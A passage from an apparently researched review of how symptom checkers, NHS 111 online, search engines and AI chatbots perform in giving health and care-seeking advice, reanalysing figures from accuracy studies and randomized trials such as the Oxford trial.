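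People may be less likely to follow advice when it is drastic. *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker* reports that the checker told 26 of the surveyed users to go to an emergency department, and 14 went. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, and nobody checked whether the other 12 needed to go. One participant in *Unveiling Usage Patterns and Explaining Usage of Symptom Checker Apps*, a 2024 German study, received the same advice and worried all day, but waited until the next morning because the symptoms had eased a little.

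Some people decide what to do before they use a symptom checker. In *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, patients in a London family doctor's waiting room tried the Ada app. Of the 494 who answered, 86% said it would not have changed what they did next. Among the rest, 63 said they would have chosen something less urgent, such as a pharmacy or a later appointment, and 6 said they would have gone to an emergency department. These answers are hypothetical, and people who have already gone to a doctor may be the hardest to persuade.

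### Planned and actual care in Portugal

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) checked people's plans against medical records, which most studies have not done. CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network, had built the symptom checker Ada into its app. Between November 2023 and October 2024, adults using it said what care they planned to seek, both before the assessment and after reading the report. The researchers then looked for any CUF visit in the following 14 days and emailed people who had none. Nearly all of the researchers worked for Ada Health or CUF. An Ada employee ran the statistical analysis, and a CUF team audited it. Germany's research ministry paid for the study.

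| | Plan before Ada, 1,338 people | Plan after Ada, same people | Plan before Ada, 717 people followed up | What those 717 did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 53.0% | 57.3% | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Primary care | 17.8% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Emergency care | 9.4% | 10.8% | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 12.6% | 5.0% | 13.0% | – |

Reading Ada's report made people more certain but changed the overall pattern of their plans very little. Cotte and colleagues say that 33% revised their plans, but this includes 30 people who were unsure both before and after reading the report. Without them, the figure is about 31%. Among people who switched from one definite level of care to another, 126 chose something more urgent and 110 something less urgent.

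The large change came later. After reading the report, people had said what they would do, but only 45% of those followed up did it. Many who had planned to see a specialist saw a primary care doctor instead. Between the second question and the visit, the app showed them buttons for booking a video consultation or a same-day appointment, which may have influenced them more than Ada's advice. Cotte and colleagues didn't record which buttons people pressed, and they accept that their results describe the advice and the booking options together.

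The same problem affects the main result. Three senior CUF doctors, who did not know the patients' plans or Ada's advice, judged what level of care each visit had needed. Among patients who did not go to an emergency department, 29.8% had planned appropriate care before the assessment, and 64.4% ended up getting it. But in the group with complete answers, the share with an appropriate plan rose only from 30.0% to 35.3% right after they read Ada's report. Cotte and colleagues note that people with an appropriate plan at that point had almost three times the odds of acting appropriately later. That is some evidence that the information helped, although their statistical model explained very little of the difference between patients.

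The article's discussion also credits the system with fewer emergency visits, but there were 152 emergency visits and only 96 plans to make one. The method may explain some of the difference, because CUF's records captured emergency visits automatically, while people who stayed at home were counted only if they answered an email. The extra visits weren't necessarily bad, since 54 of the 95 emergency visits that the doctors judged appropriate were by patients who had not planned one.

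Of the 96 people who had planned to seek emergency care, 37 went elsewhere. The doctors could not assess eight of them, but thought that 27 of the other 29 had been right to go elsewhere. The remaining two had pneumonia and a suspected wrist fracture, and Ada had recommended emergency care for both.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how many people would have changed their plans anyway as their symptoms got better or worse. The participants were also unusual. Of 16,159 people who completed the assessment, 1,470 shared their report with CUF and joined the study, and the researchers learned what 721 of them did. People planning to stay at home had little reason to share a report, so the study provides almost no evidence about self-care, the decision lay people find hardest.

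### NHS 111 online

The NHS hoped its online checker would take some pressure off the 111 telephone line. It piloted the checker at four sites in 2017 and extended it to the rest of England from 2018. *Measuring the impact introducing NHS 111 online had on the NHS 111* (Simpson, Jacques and colleagues, 2022), from the University of Sheffield, examines what happened to calls in 18 areas up to December 2019. It is part of a wider evaluation, *Impact of NHS 111 online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and Simpson, 2021).

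Simpson and colleagues estimated that triaged calls rose by 1.3% for every 1,000 online sessions in a month (confidence interval −0.4% to 2.9%), after allowing for the season and the existing upward trend. Online sessions by nearly 600,000 people had barely changed the telephone workload.

They also added up the recommendations from both services. For every 1,000 online sessions, advice to call an ambulance rose by 6.7%, advice to attend an emergency department or urgent treatment centre by 5.0%, and advice to contact primary care by 5.1%. Some increase was almost inevitable, because the total now included a new service's recommendations while the old one stayed just as busy. The last two increases were no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed the underlying trend to curve, but the rise in ambulance advice was more robust. Every area had the new service, so there was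 no control group. The study also measured only the advice people received, not where they went for care.

*A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* (2023) offers a more favourable explanation, that some of the new demand comes from people who needed care but had not known how to get it. Simpson and colleagues' data can't rule that out. Online users and callers differed in age. In Yorkshire and the Humber, 61% of online users were aged 16 to 34, compared with 31% of callers, although the two figures come from different years.

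NHS 111 Online advises few of its users to stay at home. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* (2024) reports the results of the 661,987 sessions completed in April 2024. About 10% ended with advice to call an ambulance, 11% to seek emergency treatment, 43% to use primary care and 8% to self-care. With so few sessions ending in self-care advice, it is hard to see how the service could reduce demand much. The 8% doesn't prove over-triage, though, because many people with a minor problem probably never open the site.

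### A randomized trial in Berlin

Schmieding and colleagues ran a randomized trial of Ada in 2022 and early 2023 at two emergency departments of the Charité university hospital and a nearby out-of-hours practice. Germany's health ministry funded the project, and Ada Health had no part in it. The researchers enrolled 442 walk-in patients, excluding the most urgent cases, and assigned half to use Ada on a tablet before seeing the doctor, who received a printout of its report.

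Ada made no measurable difference to patients' satisfaction with the consultation. The average score was 78.5 out of 100 with Ada and 80.8 without it, a gap smaller than the 5 points the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Doctors' satisfaction and patients' satisfaction with their care were also similar in both groups. Even so, 40% of the patients who used Ada thought it had improved the consultation, and only 2% thought it had made the consultation worse. The survey by Cocco and colleagues and the trial by Martin and colleagues had shown the same mismatch for web search.

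Average anxiety also changed little, falling by 1.7 points out of 100 after patients used Ada. Anxiety rose by more than 5 points in 18% of patients and fell by more than 5 points in 26%. The researchers did not measure the control group's anxiety at the same point, so some of these changes may just reflect time spent in a waiting room.

Two in five doctors did not look at Ada's report, which gave it less chance to affect the consultation. Schmieding and colleagues deliberately let doctors choose whether to read it, as they would in ordinary practice. Their trial also did not test how Ada affects the decision to seek care, which symptom checkers are meant to help with, because every patient had already decided to see a doctor.

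## How accurate chatbot answers are compared with search results, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers soon gave it the kinds of questions and cases they had given to symptom checkers. Most tested the model alone, scoring its replies against an answer key or asking doctors to rate them.

### Early comparisons with doctors

In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients, and had ChatGPT answer them. Health professionals who were not told who had written each reply preferred the chatbot's in 79% of their evaluations and rated it as empathetic far more often. The study, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, encouraged much of the early optimism, but it compared polished prose with quick notes by volunteers, and the chatbot's replies were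 about four times as long. The raters also did not check the replies for accuracy, and they may have guessed which were the chatbot's. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a later comparison of medication advice in which physicians outperformed ChatGPT, evaluators recognised the chatbot's replies in 209 of 210 judgments.

In *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of the GPT-3 artificial intelligence model* (2024), David Levine and colleagues tested GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on the 48 vignettes from the 2021 web search experiment. GPT-3 named the right diagnosis among its top three in 88% of cases, compared with 54% for lay people who had searched the web and 96% for physicians. It correctly judged how urgently the person needed care in 70% of cases, compared with 74% for lay people and 91% for physicians. GPT-3 was nearly as good as physicians at naming the illness but no better than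 lay people at deciding what to do about it. Later models had a similar gap between diagnosis and triage. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases but chose the right level of care in only 56%.

### The same 150 questions for search engines and language models

Unlike those two studies, *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) put the same questions to search engines and chatbots. It used 150 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is dexamethasone a good treatment for croup?", taken from three annual research contests on health misinformation, 50 each from 2020, 2021 and 2022. The contest organisers set the answers according to current medical practice. All the 2020 questions concerned COVID-19.

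The team sent each question to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and collected the top 20 pages from each. One program picked out the most relevant passage on each page, and GPT-3 then classified the passage's answer as yes, no or neither. The seven language models got the questions directly and had to reply with only "yes" or "no". They ranged from Google's small Flan-T5 to GPT-4 and included a version of Meta's Llama 3 with extra medical training.

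In a study by Fernández-Pichel and colleagues, search results gave the right answer 50% to 70% of the time, and the better language models about 80%. Much of that difference comes from the scoring. A web page that discussed croup without recommending for or against the drug in question counted as a failure, whereas the models had to pick an answer, and guessing would have scored 50%. When the researchers left out the pages that gave no clear answer, the search engines' accuracy rose to between 80% and 90%, about the same as the models'.

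They also simulated two kinds of searcher. The "lazy" one believed the first page with a clear answer, which took one or two pages to find on average. The "diligent" one read until three pages had given an answer, usually after four or five pages, and went with the majority. The diligent searcher did not make fewer wrong decisions. Both generally did worse than the models, even though they could skip unhelpful pages. The simulation also assumed that searchers understood each page correctly, which real searchers may not.

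The wording of the question greatly affected the accuracy of some models. The researchers asked each question alone, then with an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a non-expert looking for medical advice online, and then with one that claimed to come from a committee of scientists and doctors reviewing the best research. The table shows the share of the 2022 questions that each of five models got right.

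| Model | Question alone | "Non-expert" opening | "Expert" opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 56% | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-3, older version | 76% | 48% | 68% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 76% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 86% | 88% |
| Llama 3, small version | 82% | 80% | 80% |

Each question is worth two percentage points, so most of the small differences are not meaningful. But the older GPT-3 got 14 fewer of the 50 questions right when the user said they were a lay person, and ChatGPT got seven more right when the user posed as a committee of experts, which hardly any patient would think of doing. GPT-4's and Llama 3's scores varied much less on these questions, although GPT-4 got only 68% of the 2021 set right even with the expert opening.

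The team also read the explanations for questions that every model got wrong. The most common error was contradicting medical consensus, as when GPT-4 said that evening primrose oil may help with eczema. Some of the other errors are debatable. When asked whether bleach can prevent COVID-19, models replied that nobody should swallow it, which counted as wrong because bleach disinfects surfaces. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues doubt that a human would misread the question this way, but a warning against drinking bleach is a reasonable reply to a stranger. Search engines also did poorly on these questions. For the hardest ones in the 2022 set, only 4% of the top ten results gave the right answer, compared with 60% for the whole set.

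Finally, the researchers gave five of the models passages from Google's results along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This helped the weaker models most. On the 2021 questions, the older GPT-3's accuracy rose from 36% to over 70% with the expert opening. On the COVID-19 questions, four of the five models did worse when a passage was added to the plain question. With 50 questions in a set, most of the changes were too small to rule out chance. The clearest pattern appeared when the models were given three passages at once. They rarely failed when all three were right, but their accuracy fell sharply when all three were wrong, especially on the 2020 and 2021 questions.

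Every model in the study is now several generations old, so the 80% figure is no guide to current chatbots. Some of the models may also have been trained on the older questions, which the organisers published in 2020 and 2021. The finding about search results is likely to last longer, since most chatbots can now search the web.

### Care-seeking advice from 22 versions of ChatGPT

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested how accurately 22 versions of OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, judged what level of care people with symptoms needed. They used the 45 forum posts from the earlier work on representative vignettes, where people had described their own symptoms. Two of the cases were emergencies, 30 needed a doctor and 13 needed only self-care. The researchers gave each case to each model ten times and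 had it choose among those three levels.

The mix of cases makes it easy to score about 70%. A program that recognised both emergencies and sent everybody else to a doctor would get 32 of the 45 right, or 71%. The best model in the study, o1-mini, scored 74%. The table shows four of the models in order of release. The overall scores for three of them were calculated from the error counts that Kopka and colleagues published. Kappa measures how well the ten runs agreed, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

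| Model | Right overall | Self-care cases right | Agreement between runs (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% | 0% | 0.84 |
| o1-mini | 74% | 15% | 0.69 |
| o4-mini-high | 69% | 48% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 52% | 1% | 0.85 |

Kopka and colleagues conclude that accuracy stayed at roughly 70% and did not improve with newer releases, apart from worse results for the oldest model and the smallest ones. That overstates the accuracy of GPT-5.2, at least in its reasoning mode, in which it works through intermediate steps before answering. It made 217 errors in 450 answers, and 216 of them were too cautious. Only about 129 of these were in self-care cases. In the other 87 or so, the model must have sent someone who needed an ordinary appointment to an emergency department, which is 29% of its answers to cases that needed an ordinary appointment.

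The share of self-care cases that the models recognised rose and then fell. No version up to GPT-4 Turbo recognised any. Levine and colleagues had suggested that the web might contain too little discussion of self-care for models to learn from, or that the decision might need common sense. o4-mini-high, a reasoning model from early 2025, got nearly half of the self-care cases right, which favoured the common-sense explanation. But the share then fell to 26% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 17% for GPT-5.1 and 1% for GPT-5.2. Models probably don't lose an ability so quickly while improving at most other things, so it's more likely that OpenAI trained the later models to be more cautious, though this study can't test that.

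Greater willingness to recommend staying at home also led to mistakes. o4-mini-high told people to look after themselves in about 44 of the 300 answers to cases that needed a doctor. Only the two GPT-5 settings missed emergencies, in two and three of their 20 answers respectively. The set had just two emergency cases, so the study provides very little evidence of how often a chatbot would miss a heart attack.

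Across ten runs of each case, o4-mini-high was right on some runs and wrong on others for 20 of the 45 cases, so two people who type the same words can get different advice. GPT-4.5 never varied in this way, but it never recommended self-care, so it was consistently wrong on the self-care cases. Kopka and colleagues found that taking the least urgent of the ten answers raised o4-mini-high's score on self-care cases from 48% to 77%. They advise patients not to try this, because in a real emergency it would pick a falsely reassuring answer even if the other nine were right.

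All the models got a single instruction with three fixed options and could not ask follow-up questions. Real users phrase things in their own way, and Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, examined how much the phrasing matters. They collected written cases, including posts from the forum that Ayers and colleagues used, and asked models and physicians three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, and needed a test or referral. The reference answer was the majority view of three physicians, which GPT-4o matched 91.7% of the time and individual physicians matched 90.5% of the time.

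Gourabathina and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the posts in a more emotional or anxious tone. With the emotional wording, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and that of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, by 16. Some of this drop may have been justified, since a rewritten post could suggest a more serious illness. The researchers therefore also looked at only the cases in which the physicians' majority view stayed the same. In those cases, averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5's by 13, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewriting often made this worse. A frightened person may get more alarming advice than a calm one with the same symptoms. The five models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody has repeated the test on their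 successors.

### Doctors' ratings of everyday answers

Most people ask chatbots questions like "How do I get rid of my headache?" rather than asking them to sort symptoms into one of three levels. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues collected 222 such questions that people commonly type into a search engine, covering internal medicine, children's health and women's health. Between September and December 2024, they put each question, with nothing added, to the free public versions of four chatbots. Fifteen physicians rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. An answer was "problematic" if it fell below the standard of what a specialist would write to the patient, and "unsafe" if someone who acted on it could come to harm.

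| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

Unsafe answers often came from an unstated assumption about who was asking. GPT-4o suggested water or diluted fruit juice for a constipated baby, although water is dangerous for infants under six months. Its list of signs of heartburn could have reassured someone having a heart attack. Gemini told mothers with herpes that they could express milk from an affected breast and feed it to the baby, which can pass on an infection that is often fatal in infants. The most common fault was failing to ask for information the answer depended on. For example, all four chatbots did badly on how to handle bleeding in pregnancy, because the causes differ between early and late pregnancy.

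Draelos and colleagues call their study red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures, but the questions were ordinary. Only one physician rated each question, so the percentages depend partly on how strict each rater was. The team estimated that even if only 5% of answers were unsafe, the 43 million US patients who ask chatbots medical questions at least monthly would receive more than two million unsafe answers a month. The estimate assumes that all those patients' questions are as risky as the ones in the test, which left out requests for general information because they are less likely to lead to harm.

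The study also had no doctors' answers for comparison. Draelos and colleagues suppose that physicians give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, because they know the patient. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, which scored written answers about weight-loss surgery, gives some reason to doubt this. Its raters marked 17.3% of the experts' answers as incorrect, compared with 5.4% of the chatbots' answers, and found no incorrect answers from either of the two ChatGPT versions. The paper covers one narrow topic, and general written questions lack the personal details that Draelos and colleagues think make physicians safer. Still, a chatbot's error rate is hard to interpret without an error rate for the alternative, measured in the same way.

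The worst 2026 result for chatbots comes from an audit in BMJ Open by Tiller and colleagues, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*. In February 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok 50 questions each, and two experts on each topic rated the answers. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026). Grok gave more highly problematic answers than would be expected by chance.

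That fifth of answers doesn't represent what patients ordinarily see, because the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots toward bad advice. The questions also covered subjects full of misinformation: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* notes that the researchers accept this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did much better on closed questions with a single right answer, which is a reason to be cautious about accuracy scores from yes-or-no tests. They sounded confident almost throughout and declined to answer only twice.

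In October 2026, Penn State announced that chatbots answer everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy. The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3 (Yesil, 2026, *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries*). Most of them were at least two years old by then, so the figure is better read as a 2024 result published late.

### Newer models

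Tests of more recent chatbots tend to be small and to cover a single condition. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, from November 2026, put 11 questions about a wrist cartilage injury to each of four chatbots. Raters found an inaccurate or misleading statement in four answers each from Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but in none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and judged none of the 44 answers potentially harmful. These results are better than those from 2024, but a chatbot that gets one answer in five wrong would answer all 11 questions correctly about 9% of the time. The questions also assumed that the patient already knew the diagnosis, and answering them is easier than working out what a new symptom means.

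Chatbots' references are still unreliable. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of made-up sources ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek, while Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A reader who checks an answer may therefore find that the cited article doesn't exist. Search results link to real pages, and *The Reliability Gap*, another study of rosacea, found that search engines gave better information than chatbots did.

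Companies have also begun to build systems specifically for health. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, October 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which Google's health agent did better than the general-purpose Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps.

These results suggest that the best chatbots now make fewer errors on factual questions than the 2024 error rates imply. The evidence doesn't show a similar improvement in advice on how urgently to seek care. In January 2026, Kopka and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, which was among the newest models in any of these tests, and it gave worse care-seeking advice than models more than a year older. OpenAI has released newer versions since then, which could score much better or worse if they are more or less cautious.

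### AI summaries at the top of search results

For most of this period, researchers could treat search engines and chatbots as separate tools, but that has become difficult. Google began showing short answers in a box above its links in 2014. According to *The accuracy and completeness of drug information in Google snippet blocks*, a program filled the box by searching the available websites. In the newer AI Overviews, a language model writes the text using pages that the search engine has found. This is the technique that Fernández-Pichel and colleagues tried, so the quality of the summary depends heavily on the quality of those pages.

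An answer's accuracy also depends on whether the model reports its sources faithfully. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that Google showed an AI summary for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions, and that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in the summaries. The study covered searches in general, so the rate of unsupported claims may differ for health questions. An unsupported claim can still be true, and a supported claim can be false if the cited page is wrong.

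*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined about 1,500 real searches on pregnancy and baby care. When the older answer box and the AI summary appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. Only 11% of the AI summaries contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to consult a doctor. The audit measured consistency and caution, not medical accuracy, so its results can't be compared with accuracy rates for chatbots.

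In January 2026 the *Guardian* published an investigation into wrong answers in Google's AI health summaries. In the most serious example, a summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods (Health Tech World, *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals*, 2026). Specialists said that doctors normally recommend the opposite, and that following the summary could increase patients' risk of death. Google replied that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the summaries linked to reputable sources, according to AiNews. Because the journalists were looking for errors, their investigation can't show how common errors are. They also found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, which makes errors hard for outsiders to reproduce. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health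 Information*, argues that this kind of harm goes unmeasured because no record of the advice exists outside the company's own systems.

Some people ignore Google's AI Overviews. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, researchers watched people search for health information and asked them to think aloud. About a third commented on the AI Overviews, and five of them said they skipped them. One remembered Google's AI recommending that people eat rocks. Nobody ended their search at the summary. However, people may behave differently while being observed, and some users may not realise that AI wrote the summary.

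Chatbots such as Perplexity also blur the distinction by searching the web before replying. A Google search for "chest pain when breathing in" may now return a language model's answer, while a chatbot may summarize the pages Google would have listed. This complicates every trial that lets its control group use a search engine, because the trial then compares a chatbot with a mixture of web pages and machine-written answers. That mixture changes whenever the search company adjusts when its summaries appear.

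## Trials in which people decided with a chatbot, 2024 to 2026

Accuracy tests leave out the person who has to describe the symptoms and decide what to do about the reply. Two published randomized trials included such people. Participants in a German trial read advice that researchers had already obtained for them, while those in a British trial talked to the chatbot themselves. A third trial, in China, compared a chatbot directly with search engines and is larger than the other two combined, but its results have not been published.

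### Ready-made advice from Ada and ChatGPT

In March 2024, Kopka and colleagues recruited 600 adults living in Germany, with an average age of about 31 and no professional medical training. Each participant read one of 27 cases, based on posts by people wondering whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. About half then saw a result for the case from the symptom checker Ada, the others saw ChatGPT's reply, and everyone chose again.

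Three people separately entered each case into Ada, and participants saw the majority result. ChatGPT received the whole case in a single message asking how urgent it was and whether to see a doctor. The team based that wording on how people in its interviews had asked the question. The team chose Ada because it had scored well in earlier tests, so the trial shows what a good symptom checker can do, and a poor one might have misled people.

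Participants' accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% after they saw Ada's result. It went from 54.8% to 54.2% after they saw ChatGPT's reply, a change easily small enough to be due to chance. The table shows how many participants were right at each level of urgency, calculated from the percentages and group sizes that Kopka and colleagues published.

| Right answers | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
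|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| See a doctor | 130 of 157 | 131 of 157 | 129 of 154 | 132 of 154 |
| Self-care | 16 of 122 | 45 of 122 | 20 of 123 | 10 of 123 |
| All cases | 160 of 301 | 194 of 301 | 164 of 299 | 162 of 299 |

Of the 34 additional right answers in the Ada group, 29 were in self-care cases. Ada mainly helped people see that they could stay at home. Even so, 77 of the 122 participants with a self-care case chose a doctor or a hospital after reading Ada's result.

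Reading ChatGPT's reply barely changed the total number of correct choices, but the effect varied by type of case. Participants recognised five more emergencies and three more cases for a doctor, but ten fewer self-care cases. Only 50 of the 299 changed their chosen level of care, and 39 of them chose something more urgent. In the Ada group, 80 people changed, and 48 of them chose something less urgent. The ChatGPT group's shift towards more urgent care fits tests of the model alone, in which versions from that period almost never recommended self-care. Each group had only 22 emergency cases, so the gain in emergencies could easily be chance.

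In an earlier test, Ada alone had solved 19 of the same 27 cases (70%). People using Ada did better than people without it but slightly worse than Ada alone, a pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation without synergy.

Kopka and colleagues also conclude that people often ignore wrong recommendations, especially ChatGPT's, but their counts are weak evidence for this. Among participants who began with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, 72% of the Ada group (21 of 29) kept their answer, compared with 61% of the ChatGPT group (22 of 36), so participants ignored ChatGPT's wrong advice less often than Ada's. They also count 170 people in the Ada group who started out wrong and received correct advice, although only 141 people in that group started out wrong. Something in this part of the analysis must be mislabelled, but the main accuracy figures don't depend on it.

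Because the researchers typed in the cases, the trial tested only how people read advice based on a complete description and decided whether to act on it. Ada's users would normally answer its questions themselves, and some would answer badly, so the 11-point gain may be larger than ordinary users would get. The ChatGPT group could not reply, correct a misunderstanding or ask what an unfamiliar word meant. It is also unclear why Ada helped more, because the two screens differed in layout and tone as well as advice.

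### What people do before, during and after asking

The same team interviewed 24 other people, who used Ada or ChatGPT themselves while thinking aloud. From these interviews, the team built a model of how people make the decision, adapted from research on how doctors reach a diagnosis. In the original model, doctors gather information, analyse it, and integrate it into a judgment.

People already have a view of the symptoms before they use a tool, and how sure they are determines whether they ask. One participant decided from common sense that a case was probably water retention and would have consulted neither the internet nor an AI. Others recognised symptoms they had once had and chose whatever had worked then. Both trials made everyone in the chatbot groups look at a chatbot's advice, so the trials' averages include people who would not otherwise have asked for it.

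People also come with expectations about the tool. Some trusted Ada because it was an approved medical device and distrusted ChatGPT because its knowledge seemed too general. Others assumed ChatGPT must know more medicine than they did.

While a person uses the tool, it does most of the gathering and analysing of information. It raises possibilities the person had not considered and then narrows them down. Participants gave more weight to replies that referred to what they had described, and they disregarded generic ones. One complained that ChatGPT recommended seeing a doctor if the symptoms were new or worsening, even though the participant had just described them. Participants liked Ada's estimates of how many people in 100 with such symptoms have a given condition, which ChatGPT did not offer. They wanted both tools to explain their reasoning better.

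The person then has to reconcile the advice with what they already believe. They accept it if it matches their experience, but if doubts remain, they may look elsewhere and repeat the process. People who feel overwhelmed often stop searching and decide to see a doctor quickly, mainly to end the uncertainty. One participant had been fairly sure that a case was not urgent, but felt confused after ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first, even though they were still inclined to rule those out.

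A chatbot could plausibly cause over-triage by this last route without giving any wrong information, which would explain why accurate tools may not produce accurate decisions. But the description of this route comes from interviews with 24 people, 17 of them with a university degree, who were friends, relatives or acquaintances of the interviewers. The trial measured changes in people's choices but did not test the model's explanation for those changes.

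### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues ran the most discussed trial on this subject between August and October 2024. They recruited 1,298 UK adults through a survey company, balanced each group to resemble the national population, and paid participants £2.25. Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold and hay fever to gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Each scenario gave the person's symptoms and details of their daily life and medical history, some of which were irrelevant, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

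Each of three groups chatted with a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. Participants did not know which model they had. They had to use it at least once per scenario and could continue for as long as they liked. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Everyone then said which level of care they needed, on the five-level scale, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice.

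The team registered its plan in advance and collected 600 answers from each group. It replaced 98 participants because the models failed to respond to them, and therefore changed its rule for when to stop collecting data. About equal numbers dropped out of each group, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the results.

### How the right condition got lost

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the complete scenario. The table compares this result with the users' answers.

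| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The share falls between the top two rows, from the model alone to the conversation, by 29 percentage points for GPT-4o, 32 for Llama 3 and 18 for Command R+. The models were the same, so the difference must come from what happened in the conversation, including what users told them. For every model, the share falls by at least 31 more points between the conversation and the final answer, so about half of the users whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition did not write one down. Command R+ was the weakest model alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and its users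 still listed the fewest relevant conditions.

Part of the drop in accuracy from chatbots' suggestions to users' answers comes from the scoring. A conversation counted as a success if any of the chatbot's suggestions was relevant, and chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions on average, while users listed only 1.33. Bean and colleagues had asked for all the relevant conditions and did not penalise wrong ones, so a user who copied out every suggestion would have scored as well as the chatbot. Most people narrowed the list, as they would in life, but they did it poorly. The share of relevant conditions was 34.0% among chatbots' suggestions and 38.7% among users' answers, so choosing from the suggestions at random would have done nearly as well.

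The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds compare successes with failures, so the difference in the two groups' chances of success was smaller than this ratio suggests. If 33 of 100 chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 46 of 100 people in the control group did, or about 1.4 times as many. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives similar figures of more than 40% for people who used search tools and an average of 35% for chatbot users. The control group also named more of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

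The groups did not differ on the more important question of where to seek care. Across all four groups, participants chose the right level of care 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and no chatbot group scored above 44.2%. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a difference of about five points in either direction, but it rules out the large improvement that people might expect from the models' diagnostic ability.

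The models were less good at choosing the right level of care. Given the full scenario, they chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average, and Llama 3, at 48.8%, was not significantly better than the people who used it. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at a Boston hospital group, suggested this is because models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports, and much less from the free-form decisions that doctors learn to make through experience (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, The Star, 2026, first published in the New York Times).

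Participants in every group tended to choose care that was less urgent than the doctors' answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3 users chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the German trial, most errors were toward care that was too urgent. The cases probably explain much of the difference between the trials, because two-fifths of the German participants had a self-care case, where that is the only possible mistake.

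On their research group's website, Bean and colleagues summarise the trial by saying that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with a chatbot. That is fair for working out what the illness might be, but the trial gives no reason to prefer either to a chatbot for choosing care.

### How people describe symptoms and choose among suggestions

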